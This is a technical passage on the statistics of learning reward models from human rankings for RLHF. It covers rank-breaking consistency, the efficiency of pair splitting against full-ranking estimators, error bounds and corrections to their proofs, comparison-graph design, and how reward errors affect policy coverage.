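This cancellation holds in general. At the jth pick, a person chooses each remaining response with probability proportional to its weight. If a and b both remain, the odds of picking a over b therefore equal the ratio of their weights, whatever else remains, so the odds are also right on average. Comparing the response in position j with all those below it records exactly this choice. If the split leaves out some of the lower positions, whether it includes a pair depends on where the person later ranks the loser, which distorts the odds.

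Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues (2013) proved in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* that splitting rankings into all pairs, or into the winner against each loser, is consistent, while splitting them into adjacent pairs is consistent only when all rewards are equal. They fitted the pairs by a faster method than maximum likelihood, but the condition for consistency is the same, that the recorded odds equal the true odds. Khetan and Oh (2016) state the resulting rule in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*: a split that compares a position with any lower position must compare it with every lower position and give those pairs equal weight. Different positions can have different weights. Zhao and Xia determined which splits are consistent when the weights can also differ between pairs of responses. These results are for models that give each response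 a separate score, but the argument about odds also works for linear rewards.

A reward model trained only on the best and worst responses, chosen because the difference between them should be clear, still puts a above b in the example but exaggerates their difference in reward. For small reward differences and a ranking of K responses, the odds that a comes first and b last, rather than the reverse, correspond to a reward difference that is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(K-1) times too large. This factor is 1.83 for K = 4 and 2.72 for K = 9. When the policy is then trained with a penalty of strength beta, rewards that are 1.83 times too large have the same effect as a beta that is 1.83 times too small.

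A developer who tunes beta by trial and error may absorb a constant factor like this without noticing it. For larger reward differences, however, the distortion also depends on the other responses in the ranking. With three responses, best against worst gives odds of

(wa/wb) × (wa + wc)/(wb + wc).

If a has weight 2 and b has weight 1, these odds are close to 4 when c is very poor and close to 2 when c is very good.

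Incomplete rankings can cause errors even when a developer uses every known pair. If people mark only the worst of three responses, each ranking gives two pairs, one for each response that beat it. In the running example, b comes last with probability 5/12 and a with probability 1/6, so the recorded odds of a over b are 5/2 instead of the true 2. Marking only the best response doesn't cause this error, because it gives exactly the comparison of the winner with each loser.

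Khetan and Oh simulated a similar problem with groups of 128 responses, in which only 8 randomly chosen positions were known exactly. With pairs that followed their rule, the squared error fell in proportion to 1/n. The estimate was inconsistent when they chose the same number of pairs at random, although at small n it sometimes had the lower error because it varied less.

### How much information splitting loses

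For large n, the theory gives the size of the errors. Zhu and colleagues state for rankings that both estimates are approximately normally distributed around the true theta. The covariance matrix of the full-ranking estimate is I^-1/n, where I is the expected curvature (second-derivative matrix) of the full-ranking loss for one ranking. For the pair-splitting estimate it is V/n, with

V = A^-1 C A^-1.

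Here A is the expected curvature of the pair loss for one ranking, and C is the covariance of its gradient, both at the true theta. For a correct likelihood, the curvature and the gradient covariance are equal and the formula reduces to I^-1. With dependent pairs they differ. General theory says that V is at least as large as I^-1 in every direction, but not by how much. (The formula for I that Zhu and colleagues print counts each pair twice, so it needs halving.)

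The matrices are easy to calculate when all the responses have equal rewards, which makes all K! rankings equally likely. Let D be the sum of delta delta^T over all K(K-1)/2 pairs in a ranking, where delta is the feature difference between the two responses in a pair. If the features vary from ranking to ranking, D is the average of this sum. The inverse of a covariance matrix measures information, so the value of a ranking can be expressed as a number of independent comparisons.

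For one independent pair, each response wins with probability 1/2, so the comparison contributes 1/2 × 1/2 × delta delta^T. If the pair is drawn at random from the K(K-1)/2 pairs in the ranking, the average contribution is D/4 divided by the number of pairs, or D/(2K(K-1)).

*The full-ranking estimator.* When m responses remain, each is the next pick with probability 1/m, and the curvature is 1/m^2 times the sum of delta delta^T over the remaining pairs. The remaining responses are a random subset, so a given pair is among them with probability m(m-1)/(K(K-1)). The pick therefore contributes (1 - 1/m) × D/(K(K-1)) on average. Adding this up for m = 2 to K gives

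I = (K - H_K) × D/(K(K-1)), where H_K = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K.

Dividing by the information in one independent pair shows that a ranking is worth 2(K - H_K) pairs.

*The pair-splitting estimator.* The curvature A is 1/4 times the sum over all pairs, or D/4. A response in position j has won K - j pairs and lost j - 1, and each win or loss contributes half its feature vector to the gradient with opposite signs. Up to an overall sign, the gradient is therefore the sum of ((K + 1)/2 - position) × phi over the responses. In a random ranking, each position has variance (K^2 - 1)/12 and any two positions have covariance -(K + 1)/12, which gives C = (K + 1)D/12. The information is then

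V^-1 = A C^-1 A = 3D/(4(K + 1)),

and a ranking is worth 3K(K-1)/(2(K + 1)) pairs.

| K | Pairs in the ranking | Worth with full rankings | Worth with pair splitting | Relative efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 2.33 | 2.25 | 96% |
| 4 | 6 | 3.83 | 3.6 | 94% |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 | 88% |
| 20 | 190 | 32.8 | 27.1 | 83% |

As K grows, the relative efficiency tends to 3/4. For the rankings of 4 to 9 responses that OpenAI collected, splitting loses little efficiency. The pairwise estimator would need about 6% more rankings at K = 4 and 14% more at K = 9 to match the accuracy of the full-ranking estimator.

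A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, but under either method it is only about as informative as 12 independent comparisons. If ranking nine responses takes an annotator longer than making 12 separate comparisons, the separate comparisons are the better use of the time, at least when the responses are about equally good.

The same calculation shows that software that treats the split pairs as independent underestimates the error bars. It reports the covariance as A^-1/n, which is too small by a factor of (K + 1)/3, so the standard errors are too small by a factor of 1.29 at K = 4 and 1.83 at K = 9.

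These results hold only where the rewards are equal. In the running example, with weights 2, 1 and 1 and one parameter for the reward of a, the relative efficiency is 98%. It can be much lower. Suppose that one response is so bad that it almost always comes last, and the other K - 1 are equally good. For estimating how bad it is, the relative efficiency is 2(K-1)/(K H_(K-1)), which is 82% at K = 4 and 65% at K = 9, and tends to zero as K grows. In the rare case that someone picks the bad response first out of nine, the pair loss counts eight wins, although they all come from one pick.

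### Weighting the pairs

Much of this inefficiency comes from giving all pairs equal weight. Khetan and Oh weight each pair by 1/(K - j), where j is the position of the better response. The first pick produces K - 1 pairs and the last produces one, so these weights give every pick the same total weight. When all rewards are equal, this weighting raises the relative efficiency to 97% at both K = 4 and K = 9.

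Weighting the pairs removes the loss of efficiency at equal rewards. If each pair gets weight 1/(K - j + 1), where j is the rank of its preferred response, the gradient of the weighted pair loss at equal rewards is exactly half that of the full-ranking loss. The weight is one divided by the number of responses still available when the preferred one is chosen. For K = 3, the two pairs that include the top-ranked response get weight 1/3 and the remaining pair gets 1/2. Zhao and Xia use these weights in a worked example.

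Khetan and Oh compared the methods in a simulation with 1,024 items, where each person saw 128 and ranked only the top few. Their weights gave an error indistinguishable from that of the full-ranking estimator, while equal weights gave a larger error. Existing consistency theory covers their weighted version because it gives the same weight to all pairs whose higher-ranked item is in the same position.

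### Experiments

Zhu and colleagues compared the two standard estimators on simulated rankings. They drew theta and the features from a three-dimensional Gaussian distribution and used between 10 and 500 rankings, with K = 4 and K = 9. Both estimates approached the true theta as the number of rankings grew. The full-ranking estimator had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger at K = 9, consistent with the calculation above. Because the rankings were generated from the Plackett-Luce model, the results confirm the theory under its own assumptions but are not evidence about human rankings.

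Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, tested both losses in a full training loop with a simulated robot arm. The AI model GPT-5.6 Luna ranked K images of the scene by how close the task was to completion in each. They fitted a neural reward model to these rankings with either the full-ranking loss or the pair loss, trained the robot's policy on the learned reward, and repeated the process with new images. After a warm-up period, each training iteration used four rankings. The table shows the average success rate over five training runs.

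| Task | K | Full-ranking loss | Pair loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open a drawer | 3 | 74% | 83% |
| Open a drawer | 4 | 86% | 84% |
| Open a drawer | 5 | 81% | 89% |
| Close a door | 3 | 40% | 44% |
| Close a door | 4 | 48% | 52% |
| Close a door | 5 | 54% | 47% |
| Press a button | 3 | 22% | 36% |
| Press a button | 4 | 41% | 45% |
| Press a button | 5 | 26% | 7% |

The pair loss did better in six of the nine comparisons. The largest difference favoured the full-ranking loss, on the button task with K = 5. Its p-value was 0.045, or 0.405 after correction for multiple comparisons. Katkuri and colleagues still regard it as evidence that keeping the whole ranking can help, but the largest of nine differences could easily be this big by chance.

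The experiment was very unlikely to detect the advantage that theory predicts. When all rewards are equal, the pair-splitting estimator has a relative efficiency of 92% to 96% for K between 3 and 5, but the standard errors of the success rates were as high as 22 percentage points. The amount of ranking data may not have been the main limitation either, because training on the same number of single pairs, which provide far fewer comparisons, worked about as well as training on rankings, with success rates of 89%, 39% and 38% on the three tasks. The results suggest that the choice of loss matters less than other sources of variation in this setting, but they do not show that the losses are equivalent, and the experiment used no human rankings.

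### The case for splitting

Researchers first split rankings into pairs largely to save computation. Azari Soufiani and colleagues report that, with m responses and n complete rankings, the classical algorithm for the full-ranking estimator takes on the order of m^3 n operations per iteration. Their method based on all pairs takes about m^2 n, plus the work of solving one system of m equations. On simulated rankings of ten items, it was much faster than the classical algorithm and had about the same squared error. Using only the top few positions was faster still but less accurate.

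Splitting into pairs saves much more computation for some incomplete rankings. If people report only which response came tenth and which ones ranked above and below it, the exact likelihood sums over all 9! = 362,880 possible orders of the top nine. Comparing the tenth response with each one below it avoids this sum and is still consistent. Khetan and Oh's bounds, proved for such partial rankings, suggest that for position p this multiplies the squared error by at most about p, ignoring logarithmic factors. Their second paper, *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank*, presents a series of intermediate methods that use more computation to reduce the amount of data needed.

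For complete rankings and a neural reward model, this advantage mostly disappears, because nearly all the computation goes into running the network on each response, and both losses need the same K scores. For K = 9, the full-ranking loss then takes 8 logarithms of sums and the pairwise loss takes 36 sigmoids, both negligible next to running the network. Splitting takes more computation if the developer treats the 36 pairs as separate training examples, since the network then processes 72 responses instead of 9. Ouyang and colleagues avoided this by keeping all the pairs from one ranking in a single training step. They also found that shuffling the pairs into one dataset made the reward model overfit after a single pass.

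The better argument today for splitting rankings into pairs is that it assumes only that each pair follows the Bradley-Terry model, not that people build their rankings from the top down. This matters when people instead rank from the bottom up, discarding the worst response first.

In the running example, the bottom-up model gives probability 4/15 each to abc and acb, 2/15 each to bac and cab, and 1/10 each to bca and cba. Splitting the rankings into all pairs still gives odds of 2 for a over b. The full-ranking estimator converges to about 1.94, and comparing the winner with each loser gives 16/7, or about 2.29. The full-ranking estimator's error is small here but grows with the length of the ranking. At K = 9, the estimator understates small reward differences by about 21%.

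Using all pairs is also a good choice under other noise distributions. Zhao and Xia recommend splitting rankings into all pairs with equal weights when the errors in people's impressions have a symmetric distribution, such as a Gaussian. The pair probabilities then come from that model instead of the Bradley-Terry model. *Computing parametric ranking models via rankbreaking* gives a general condition under which using all pairs is the only consistent split. The consistency of pairing the winner with each loser is therefore partly specific to the Plackett-Luce model.

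The estimators can give different estimates on real rankings. Azari Soufiani and colleagues fitted 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, which the Plackett-Luce model describes poorly. Their all-pairs method matched the full-ranking estimator less well than it had on simulated data, as one would expect if the two were converging to different values. The researchers treated the full-ranking estimate from the whole dataset as correct, so the experiment cannot show which method came closer to people's actual preferences.

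A developer can test whether the Plackett-Luce model fits by comparing the two estimates, which should approach each other as n grows if the model holds. If they still differ by more than sampling error can explain, the model does not describe the rankings. The pair-splitting estimate is then safer only if the Bradley-Terry model still fits the pairs.

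## How fast the reward estimate improves

Both estimators approach the true reward as rankings accumulate, but consistency alone does not limit how many rankings this takes. For linear rewards, the typical error in a predicted reward difference shrinks like the square root of d/n, so halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. The published bounds also include one factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards and another that grows like the fourth power of K. Only part of the exponential factor reflects the actual error, and the factor in K is entirely an artifact of the proof.

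### The bound for pairs

Zhu and colleagues prove for pairs that, with probability at least 1 - delta,

||theta_hat - theta||_Sigma ≤ C × sqrt((d + log(1/delta))/(gamma^2 n)).

Here theta_hat is the maximum likelihood estimate, C is an unspecified constant, and gamma depends on the reward range. Because delta is now the allowed probability of failure, z denotes the feature difference between two compared responses. The squared norm ||v||_Sigma^2 = v^T Sigma v is again the average of (v · z)^2 over the compared pairs.

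If v is the error in theta, then v · z is the error in the predicted reward difference for one pair. The bound therefore limits the root mean square of this error over the pairs in the data.

The weighting by Sigma matters because the error can be large in directions that the data rarely cover. Suppose people make 1,000 comparisons. In 990 of them the responses differ only in whether they cite a source, in the other 10 they differ only in conciseness, and the true theta is (log 2, log 3). The typical error is then about 0.067 for the citation parameter and 0.73 for the conciseness parameter. The weighted norm multiplies the squared errors by 0.99 and 0.01, the shares of the comparisons, so the two features contribute about equally (0.0045 and 0.0053), and the total error, the square root of their sum, is about 0.1. This total is a good measure of the model's accuracy on comparisons like those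 in the data, but a policy that has to trade conciseness against citing sources is affected by the much larger error in the conciseness parameter.

### Why the error shrinks at this rate

The proof combines two facts: the average loss curves upward away from the true theta, and its slope at the true theta is small.

Take the curvature first. In a direction v, the second derivative of the loss is the average of p(1-p)(v · z)^2, where p is the predicted probability that the first response wins. If p(1-p) is at least gamma for every pair and every allowed theta, this is at least gamma × ||v||_Sigma^2. Write e for the error theta_hat - theta and g for the gradient of the loss at the true theta. Then

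loss(theta_hat) ≥ loss(theta) + g · e + (gamma/2) ||e||_Sigma^2.

But theta_hat minimises the loss, so loss(theta_hat) is no larger than loss(theta). Rearranging, and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, gives

(gamma/2) ||e||_Sigma^2 ≤ -g · e ≤ sqrt(g^T Sigma^-1 g) × ||e||_Sigma,

and so ||e||_Sigma ≤ (2/gamma) × sqrt(g^T Sigma^-1 g).

The last step is to bound the gradient g. Apart from its sign, g is the average over comparisons of z times a residual, the outcome (1 or 0) minus its true probability p. Each residual has mean zero and variance p(1-p), which is at most 1/4. The comparisons are independent, so the cross terms have mean zero, and the expected value of g^T Sigma^-1 g is at most 1/(4n) times the average of z^T Sigma^-1 z. That average is the trace of Sigma^-1 Sigma, the d × d identity matrix, so it equals d. The expected value is therefore at most d/(4n), however unevenly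 the data cover the directions.

Putting the two parts together, the expected squared error in the weighted norm is at most

(4/gamma^2) × d/(4n) = d/(gamma^2 n).

Zhu and colleagues get their high-probability version by applying a concentration inequality to the same quadratic form, which adds the log(1/delta).

If Sigma is singular, a small multiple lambda of the identity matrix is added to it. This adds a term lambda B^2 under the square root in the error bound, where B is the assumed upper bound on the length of theta. The resulting guarantee only restates that assumption along a null direction of Sigma, because the data contain no information about theta in that direction.

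### The price of a wide reward range

Suppose every feature vector has length at most L. Rewards then lie between -LB and LB, reward differences can reach 2LB, and the smallest possible value of p(1-p) is

gamma = 1/(2 + exp(2LB) + exp(-2LB)).

This is the formula in the proof. The lemma itself prints LB in place of 2LB, which gives values that are too large (0.197 instead of 0.105 at LB = 1). Because gamma enters the bound squared, the number of comparisons that guarantees a given error grows very quickly:

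| LB | Largest reward difference | Win probability at that difference | gamma | Comparisons needed, relative to LB = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 35 |
| 3 | 6 | 99.75% | 0.0025 | 1,800 |
| 5 | 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 5.3 million |

Some of the error's growth with the range of scores is unavoidable. If one response scores 10 higher than another, it wins 99.995% of the time, so 1,000 comparisons will most likely contain no upset. The data would then look the same if the difference were 20. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) shows that the worst-case error of any estimator grows without limit if the scores can be arbitrarily large.

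The square is an artifact of the proof. The proof uses the smallest possible p(1-p) for the curvature and the largest, 1/4, for the gradient, but no single comparison can have both. If every pair had the same win probability p, the squared error for large n would be d/(p(1-p)n), where p(1-p) is not squared. At LB = 5, even if every pair had the maximum reward difference of 10, this would be about 22,000 × d/n, while the bound gives 485 million × d/n.

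Most pairs are also far from the extreme. The agreement rate among OpenAI's contractors corresponds to a reward difference of roughly 1.6, where p(1-p) is about 0.14 and the squared error is about 7d/n. For a reward model with 4,096 frozen features and a target error of 0.5 in the reward differences, the large-n formula then gives about 117,000 comparisons, and the bound with LB = 1 gives about 1.5 million. For learners that choose their own comparisons, Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, remove the exponential factor from the leading term and attribute it to loose analysis.

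Both figures weight all 4,096 features equally, which may be too pessimistic. Zhu and colleagues remark that the features of meaningful text usually lie near a low-dimensional surface. If we keep lambda in the proof, the trace becomes the sum of s/(s + lambda) over the eigenvalues s of Sigma, so a direction with an eigenvalue far below lambda contributes little. Suppose 50 eigenvalues equal 0.02 and the other 4,046 equal 0.000001. With lambda = 0.0001, the sum is about 90, and the bound falls from 1.5 million comparisons to about 33,000. Keeping lambda also adds a lambda B^2 term, which is negligible here if B = 1. So the relevant d is closer to the number of directions in which responses differ substantially than to the width of the network.

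### Longer rankings and the factor K^4

For rankings, Zhu and colleagues prove separate bounds for the two estimators. The pair-splitting estimator gets the same bound as before, with no factor of K. The full-ranking estimator gets

C × sqrt(K^4 (d + log(1/delta))/(gamma^2 n)),

with a smaller gamma, exp(-4LB). Taken literally, this says that the guaranteed error is 16 times larger for rankings of four and 81 times larger for rankings of nine, for the estimator that is more accurate when n is large. Zhu and colleagues themselves suspect that their analysis is loose.

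The factor comes from how the two printed proofs bound the curvature. Both bound the squared size of the gradient by about K^4 (d + log(1/delta))/n. In the pair-splitting proof, each ranking adds K(K-1)/2 terms to the loss, so the curvature is at least gamma K(K-1)/2, and dividing by it cancels the K^4. In the full-ranking proof, Zhu and colleagues bound the curvature below only by a constant, so the K^4 remains.

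The gradient step of both proofs also contains a mistake. It expresses g as a sum over all nK(K-1)/2 pairs, with each z multiplied by its own random coefficient, and then bounds the sum of the squared coefficients by a quantity that does not depend on n. This bound cannot hold as written. With pair splitting and equal rewards, every coefficient is 1/2 or -1/2, so the sum of squares is nK(K-1)/8, which grows in proportion to n.

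The trace argument from the proof for pairs repairs this. Write M for K(K-1)/2. For pair splitting, the curvature is at least gamma M in the weighted norm. Within one ranking the M coefficients are dependent, but by Cauchy-Schwarz the dependence costs at most a factor of M, so the expected value of g^T Sigma^-1 g is at most M^2 d/(4n). The expected squared error is then at most

(4/(gamma^2 M^2)) × M^2 d/(4n) = d/(gamma^2 n),

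the same as for pairs. So the theorem's rate is right even though its printed proof is not.

This bound still doesn't improve with longer rankings, because Cauchy-Schwarz covers the case where all M pairs err together. The noisy-score form of the Plackett-Luce model excludes that case, since redrawing the random error in one response's score can change the outcome of only the K-1 pairs containing that response. The Efron-Stein inequality, which bounds a function's variance by the effect of redrawing its inputs one at a time, then reduces the gradient bound to (K-1)Md/n. The squared error is at most 8d/(gamma^2 K n), which falls as K grows.

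For the full-ranking estimator, the curvature adds up over the K-1 picks. When all rewards are equal, a ranking is worth 2(K - H_K) independent pairs, as calculated earlier, with H_K = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. For large n, the expected squared error is 2d/((K - H_K)n), which is 4d/n for K = 2, 1.04d/n for K = 4 and 0.32d/n for K = 9. Rankings of nine have about 28% of the typical error of the same number of pairs, whereas the printed factor would make their error 20 times that of the pairs. With unequal rewards in a fixed range, the curvature still grows in proportion to K, because any given pair remains available through the first half of the picks with a probability that depends on the range but not on K.

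Lee and colleagues list two later ranking bounds that also worsen as K^3, then prove one that improves with K when the learner chooses what people rank. But a bound that improves with K has existed since 2014 for the case where each response has its own score.

### Which responses people compare

When each response has its own score, d is the number of responses and Sigma is the scaled Laplacian of the comparison graph. For pairwise comparisons, Shah and colleagues prove that the maximum likelihood estimator has squared error of order d/n in the weighted norm for every connected graph, once n is large enough. No estimator can improve on this by more than a constant factor that depends on the reward range.

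The graph matters as soon as one asks about pairs that people did not compare. Suppose ten equally good responses share 900 comparisons. In a complete graph, people compare every pair 20 times. In a star, they compare one central response with each of the others 100 times, and in a chain they compare each response with the next one 100 times. The standard large-n formulas give the following typical errors in the score differences:

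| Graph | Error for compared pairs | Error for the worst pair | Growth of the total squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 0.20 | 0.20 | d^2/n |
| Star | 0.20 | 0.28 | d^2/n |
| Chain | 0.20 | 0.60 | d^3/n |

The first column is the same throughout, as the theorem about the weighted norm predicts. In the complete graph, 20 direct comparisons plus the indirect evidence provide as much information as 100 direct comparisons in the chain. But the error in the estimated difference between the two ends of the chain is the sum of nine independent errors. The total squared error of the scores is (d+1)/3 times as large for a chain as for a complete graph, which is about 3.7 times for ten responses and 34 times for a hundred.

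Shah and colleagues could not determine the rate for the chain. Their lower bound on the error is d^3/n, but their upper bound, which uses the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian (of order 1/d^3 for a chain), is d^4/n. They also could not determine the rate for two dense groups joined by a single link. In their simulations with scores on the same scale, chains and joined groups had the largest errors, and complete graphs and stars had the smallest. Expanders, which are sparse graphs without bottlenecks, also achieve d^2/n, and Shah and colleagues recommend them over the complete graph when there are too few comparisons to cover every pair.

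Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014) independently proved similar bounds for rankings at about the same time, in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*. If each person ranks K responses drawn at random, the total squared error of the full-ranking estimator is at most of order d^2 log(d)/(nK), and no assignment of responses to people can do better than order d^2/(nK). Since each response appears in about nK/d rankings, the average squared error per score is roughly one divided by the number of times a response appears. Hajek and colleagues also derive a lower bound for unbiased estimators, with the same K - H_K as the calculation above.

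They prove the same rate for splitting into all pairs, and for a more wasteful split into K/2 pairs that share no responses. Such pairs are independent under the Plackett-Luce model because their outcomes depend on the random errors of different responses. Although the rate is the same, the disjoint split uses less of the information in each ranking. A ranking of nine responses gives only four disjoint pairs, but it is worth 12.3 pairs to the full-ranking estimator.

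The constants make the upper bound useless for planning. With scores between -1 and 1, ten responses and 225 rankings of four, the formula of Hajek and colleagues bounds the distance between the estimated and true scores at about 1,250. Any two score vectors in that range are at most 6.3 apart. The actual error would be around 0.4 if the scores were equal and each response appeared equally often.

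All these rates rely on the model to infer how two responses compare from the chain of comparisons linking them. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) contrasts them with the noisy sorting model, in which the better response wins with a fixed probability above one half, however large the gap. Under that model, a connected graph is not enough to recover the full ranking. If the graph is a star, with every response compared only with the central one, we can learn which responses are better than the centre but cannot rank them against each other, however much data we collect.

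For a reward model with shared features, bottlenecks in the graph matter less than directions in which Sigma is small. The results for separate scores apply more directly to leaderboards such as Arena, where d is the number of language models.

### Sharper bounds and confidence sets

Shah and colleagues conjectured that these rates are determined exactly by the trace of the inverse of the Laplacian (leaving out its zero eigenvalue), divided by n. For a chain, this trace is about d^3/6, so the conjecture, if true, would close the gap and make the rate scale as d^3/n.

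For pairs with linear rewards, Li and Xu (2026) prove in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* that every estimator has a worst-case squared error of at least a constant times tr(Sigma^-1)/n, once n is large enough. They also show that the maximum likelihood estimator achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the reward range. Older bounds replace tr(Sigma^-1) with d divided by the smallest eigenvalue of Sigma, which is larger in both examples. With 990 and 10 comparisons, tr(Sigma^-1) is 101 and the older quantity is 200. For a chain of ten responses, they are about 149 and 919.

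The largest error among the compared pairs depends on what Li and Xu call the coherence, which is the largest value of z^T Sigma^-1 z over those pairs, divided by d. The average value divided by d is always 1, by the trace identity used in the proof above. In the example the coherence is 50, because only the ten comparisons about conciseness carry information about the conciseness parameter. The worst squared error on a compared pair is then of order 50d/n, and n has to be correspondingly larger before the rates apply. A developer can calculate the coherence before collecting any labels.

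Li and Xu also drop the assumption that the developer knows a bound on theta. They give a sample size, which depends on the design, above which the unconstrained estimate is finite and unique with high probability. They first show that the estimate is close to the true theta in every compared direction, so their analysis can use the curvature near the true theta instead of the smallest curvature in the whole allowed set. They then split the error into a random part that shrinks like 1/sqrt(n), a systematic bias of higher order, and a remainder. The random part dominates only at sample sizes larger than the one needed for the estimate to exist, so a finite estimate can still be noticeably biased.

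These bounds contain unspecified constants, so none of them gives usable error bars. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) gives exact guarantees for the order of the responses, as opposed to their rewards. Its confidence sets for ranks are valid at any sample size, including for Plackett-Luce data in which people see a subset and mark only their favourite. The method treats each choice as the result of the scores and a hidden uniform random number, which turns the data into linear inequalities on the unknowns. Such a set can show that a response is among the top three, but not how much better it is than the fourth.

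### Nonlinear and neural rewards

Developers usually train the whole network and not only its last layer, so the reward is not linear in the parameters. Zhu and colleagues cover this case for pairs. They assume that the reward has a gradient of length at most a1 and second derivatives of size at most a2 with respect to the parameters, and they define Sigma from the gradients at the true parameters. Their bound is

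C × sqrt((d + log(1/delta))/(gamma^2 n) + (lambda + a2/gamma + a1 a2 B) B^2).

For a linear reward, a2 is zero, which gives the earlier result. For a nonlinear reward, the terms with a2 do not contain n, so more data does not reduce them. With gamma = 0.105, a1 = B = 1 and a modest a2 of 0.1, these terms add up to about 1.05 under the root.

These terms come from the curvature step. When the reward is nonlinear in its parameters, the second derivative of the loss gains a term equal to the prediction error in each comparison times the second derivative of the reward difference, and this term can be negative. The gradients also change between the true parameters and the estimate. Zhu and colleagues bound both effects by their largest possible size, which subtracts a fixed amount from the curvature at every n.

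A better proof could not remove the problem entirely, because the parameters of a nonlinear model may not be identified. For example, with a single feature phi, the reward theta1 × theta2 × phi(x, y) is the same for the parameters (1, -1) and (-1, 1), so the estimator may return either one, even with unlimited data. If the true parameters are (1, -1) and the compared responses differ by 1 in phi, the other solution has an error of 4 in the weighted norm, although it makes identical predictions. Neural networks have many such symmetries, so a guarantee for them should concern reward differences rather than the parameters.

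A standard argument about maximum likelihood provides one, and it works for rankings as well as pairs. Suppose there are N candidate reward functions and one of them is true. Let h^2 measure how far a candidate's distribution q over the outcomes of one ranking is from the true distribution p:

h^2 = 1 - (sum over outcomes of sqrt(p × q)).

The expected value of sqrt(q/p) under the true distribution is 1 - h^2, which is at most exp(-h^2). Over n independent rankings, the expected square root of the candidate's likelihood ratio is therefore at most exp(-sum of h^2). By Markov's inequality, applied to all N candidates at once, with probability at least 1 - delta no candidate's square root exceeds (N/delta) × exp(-sum of h^2). But the maximum likelihood estimate has a likelihood ratio of at least 1, so its average h^2 is at most log(N/delta)/n. Converting from probabilities to rewards gives

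average squared error in the reward differences ≤ 2 log(N/delta)/(gamma^2 n).

This bound goes to zero as n grows and involves no second derivatives. A network with d parameters stored in 16 bits each can represent at most 2^(16d) functions, so log N is at most 11.1d and the rate is again d/n. The same argument yields a bound for the full-ranking estimator without any power of K, which confirms that the K^4 factor was an artefact.

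The bound holds only if one of the networks represents the true reward exactly and training finds the global maximum of the likelihood, which nobody can verify for a large network. The error is again averaged over comparisons like those in the data. Above all, n must be much larger than the number of parameters. For an error of 0.5 with gamma = 0.105, the bound requires about 8,000 rankings per parameter, or nearly 50 trillion for a reward model with 6 billion parameters like OpenAI's. OpenAI's reward model worked after training on data for about 33,000 prompts, so its accuracy must depend on something the parameter count doesn't capture, such as what the network had learned before it was trained on rankings.

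## Coverage: from a reward estimate to a good policy

The error bounds for reward estimates limit only the average error over comparisons like those in the data, but a policy trained on the estimate favours the responses with the highest estimated reward. A response can score highest because it is good or because the model overestimates its reward, and overestimation becomes likely when there are many candidates.

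Suppose one response to a prompt has a reward of 1, which the model estimates exactly. Another 100 responses have a true reward of 0, and the model estimates each with an independent Gaussian error of standard deviation 0.5. At least one of these 100 estimates is above 1 with probability 90%. When that happens, the greedy policy, which always picks the response with the highest estimate, loses the full reward of 1, twice the standard deviation of the errors. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) lists limited coverage and the mismatch between the data and the target policy among the fundamental challenges of offline learning.

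### Four responses and one unlucky comparison

Zhu and colleagues prove, for pairwise comparisons, that the greedy policy can stay bad however many comparisons people make. Their example has one prompt with four responses, and the true theta is (-1, 0.1, 0.9).

| Response | Features | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| y1 | (1, 1, 0) | -0.9 |
| y2 | (1, 0, 0) | -1 |
| y3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| y4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

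The third feature is always zero and is included only so that the entries of theta can sum to zero, as Zhu and colleagues require. Of the n human comparisons, n - 1 are between y1 and y2, and one is between y2 and y3. None includes y4, the best response.

Since y1 and y2 differ only in the second feature, their comparisons determine theta2 but give no information about theta1, which comes only from the single comparison of y2 with y3. Although y3 is the better response, y2 wins with probability sigmoid(-1), about 0.27. When it does, the likelihood keeps rising with theta1, so the maximum likelihood estimate of theta1 is as high as the bound on theta allows. With the bound B = 2 that Zhu and colleagues use, this is about 1.36, while the true value is -1. The estimated reward is then higher for y1 and y2, the two responses with the first feature, than for y3 and y4. The greedy policy therefore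 picks y1 or y2, whose true reward is at least 1 lower than that of y4.

A larger n only adds comparisons of y1 with y2, which makes the reward model look more accurate on average. With n = 10,000 and a misleading comparison of y2 with y3, the root mean square error over the compared pairs is typically about 0.03, because the error of 2.36 in theta1 affects only one comparison in 10,000.

The theorem correctly states that the expected suboptimality is at least 0.1 for every n greater than 1, although the printed proof unnecessarily assumes that n is above 500. Whenever the estimate of theta1 is positive, the greedy policy picks y1 or y2. After a misleading comparison, the estimate can fail to be positive only if y1 wins nearly all its comparisons with y2, which can make theta2 so high that a positive theta1 would violate the bound. The probability of this never exceeds about 2%, so the expected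 suboptimality is at least 0.26 for every n greater than 1.

Zhu and colleagues also simulated the example with n between 10 and 500. The reward estimate converged in the weighted norm, but the greedy policy did not become good. They connect this failure to overoptimisation, in which the true reward first rises and then falls as developers train a policy harder against a reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton reported this effect in 2022.

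### Measuring coverage

With linear rewards, the value of a policy is theta · E[phi(x, y)], where x is a random prompt and y is the policy's response. Let u be this average feature vector minus a fixed reference vector v. The error in the policy's estimated value, relative to the reference, is then (theta_hat - theta) · u, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

|(theta_hat - theta) · u| ≤ ||theta_hat - theta||_Sigma × ||Sigma^(-1/2) u||.

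The estimation bound limits the first factor. The second factor,

||Sigma^(-1/2) (E[phi(x, y)] - v)||,

is the coverage coefficient of the policy. A large coefficient means poor coverage. If u lies in a direction that only a share s of the comparisons test, and those pairs differ by exactly u, the coefficient is 1/sqrt(s).

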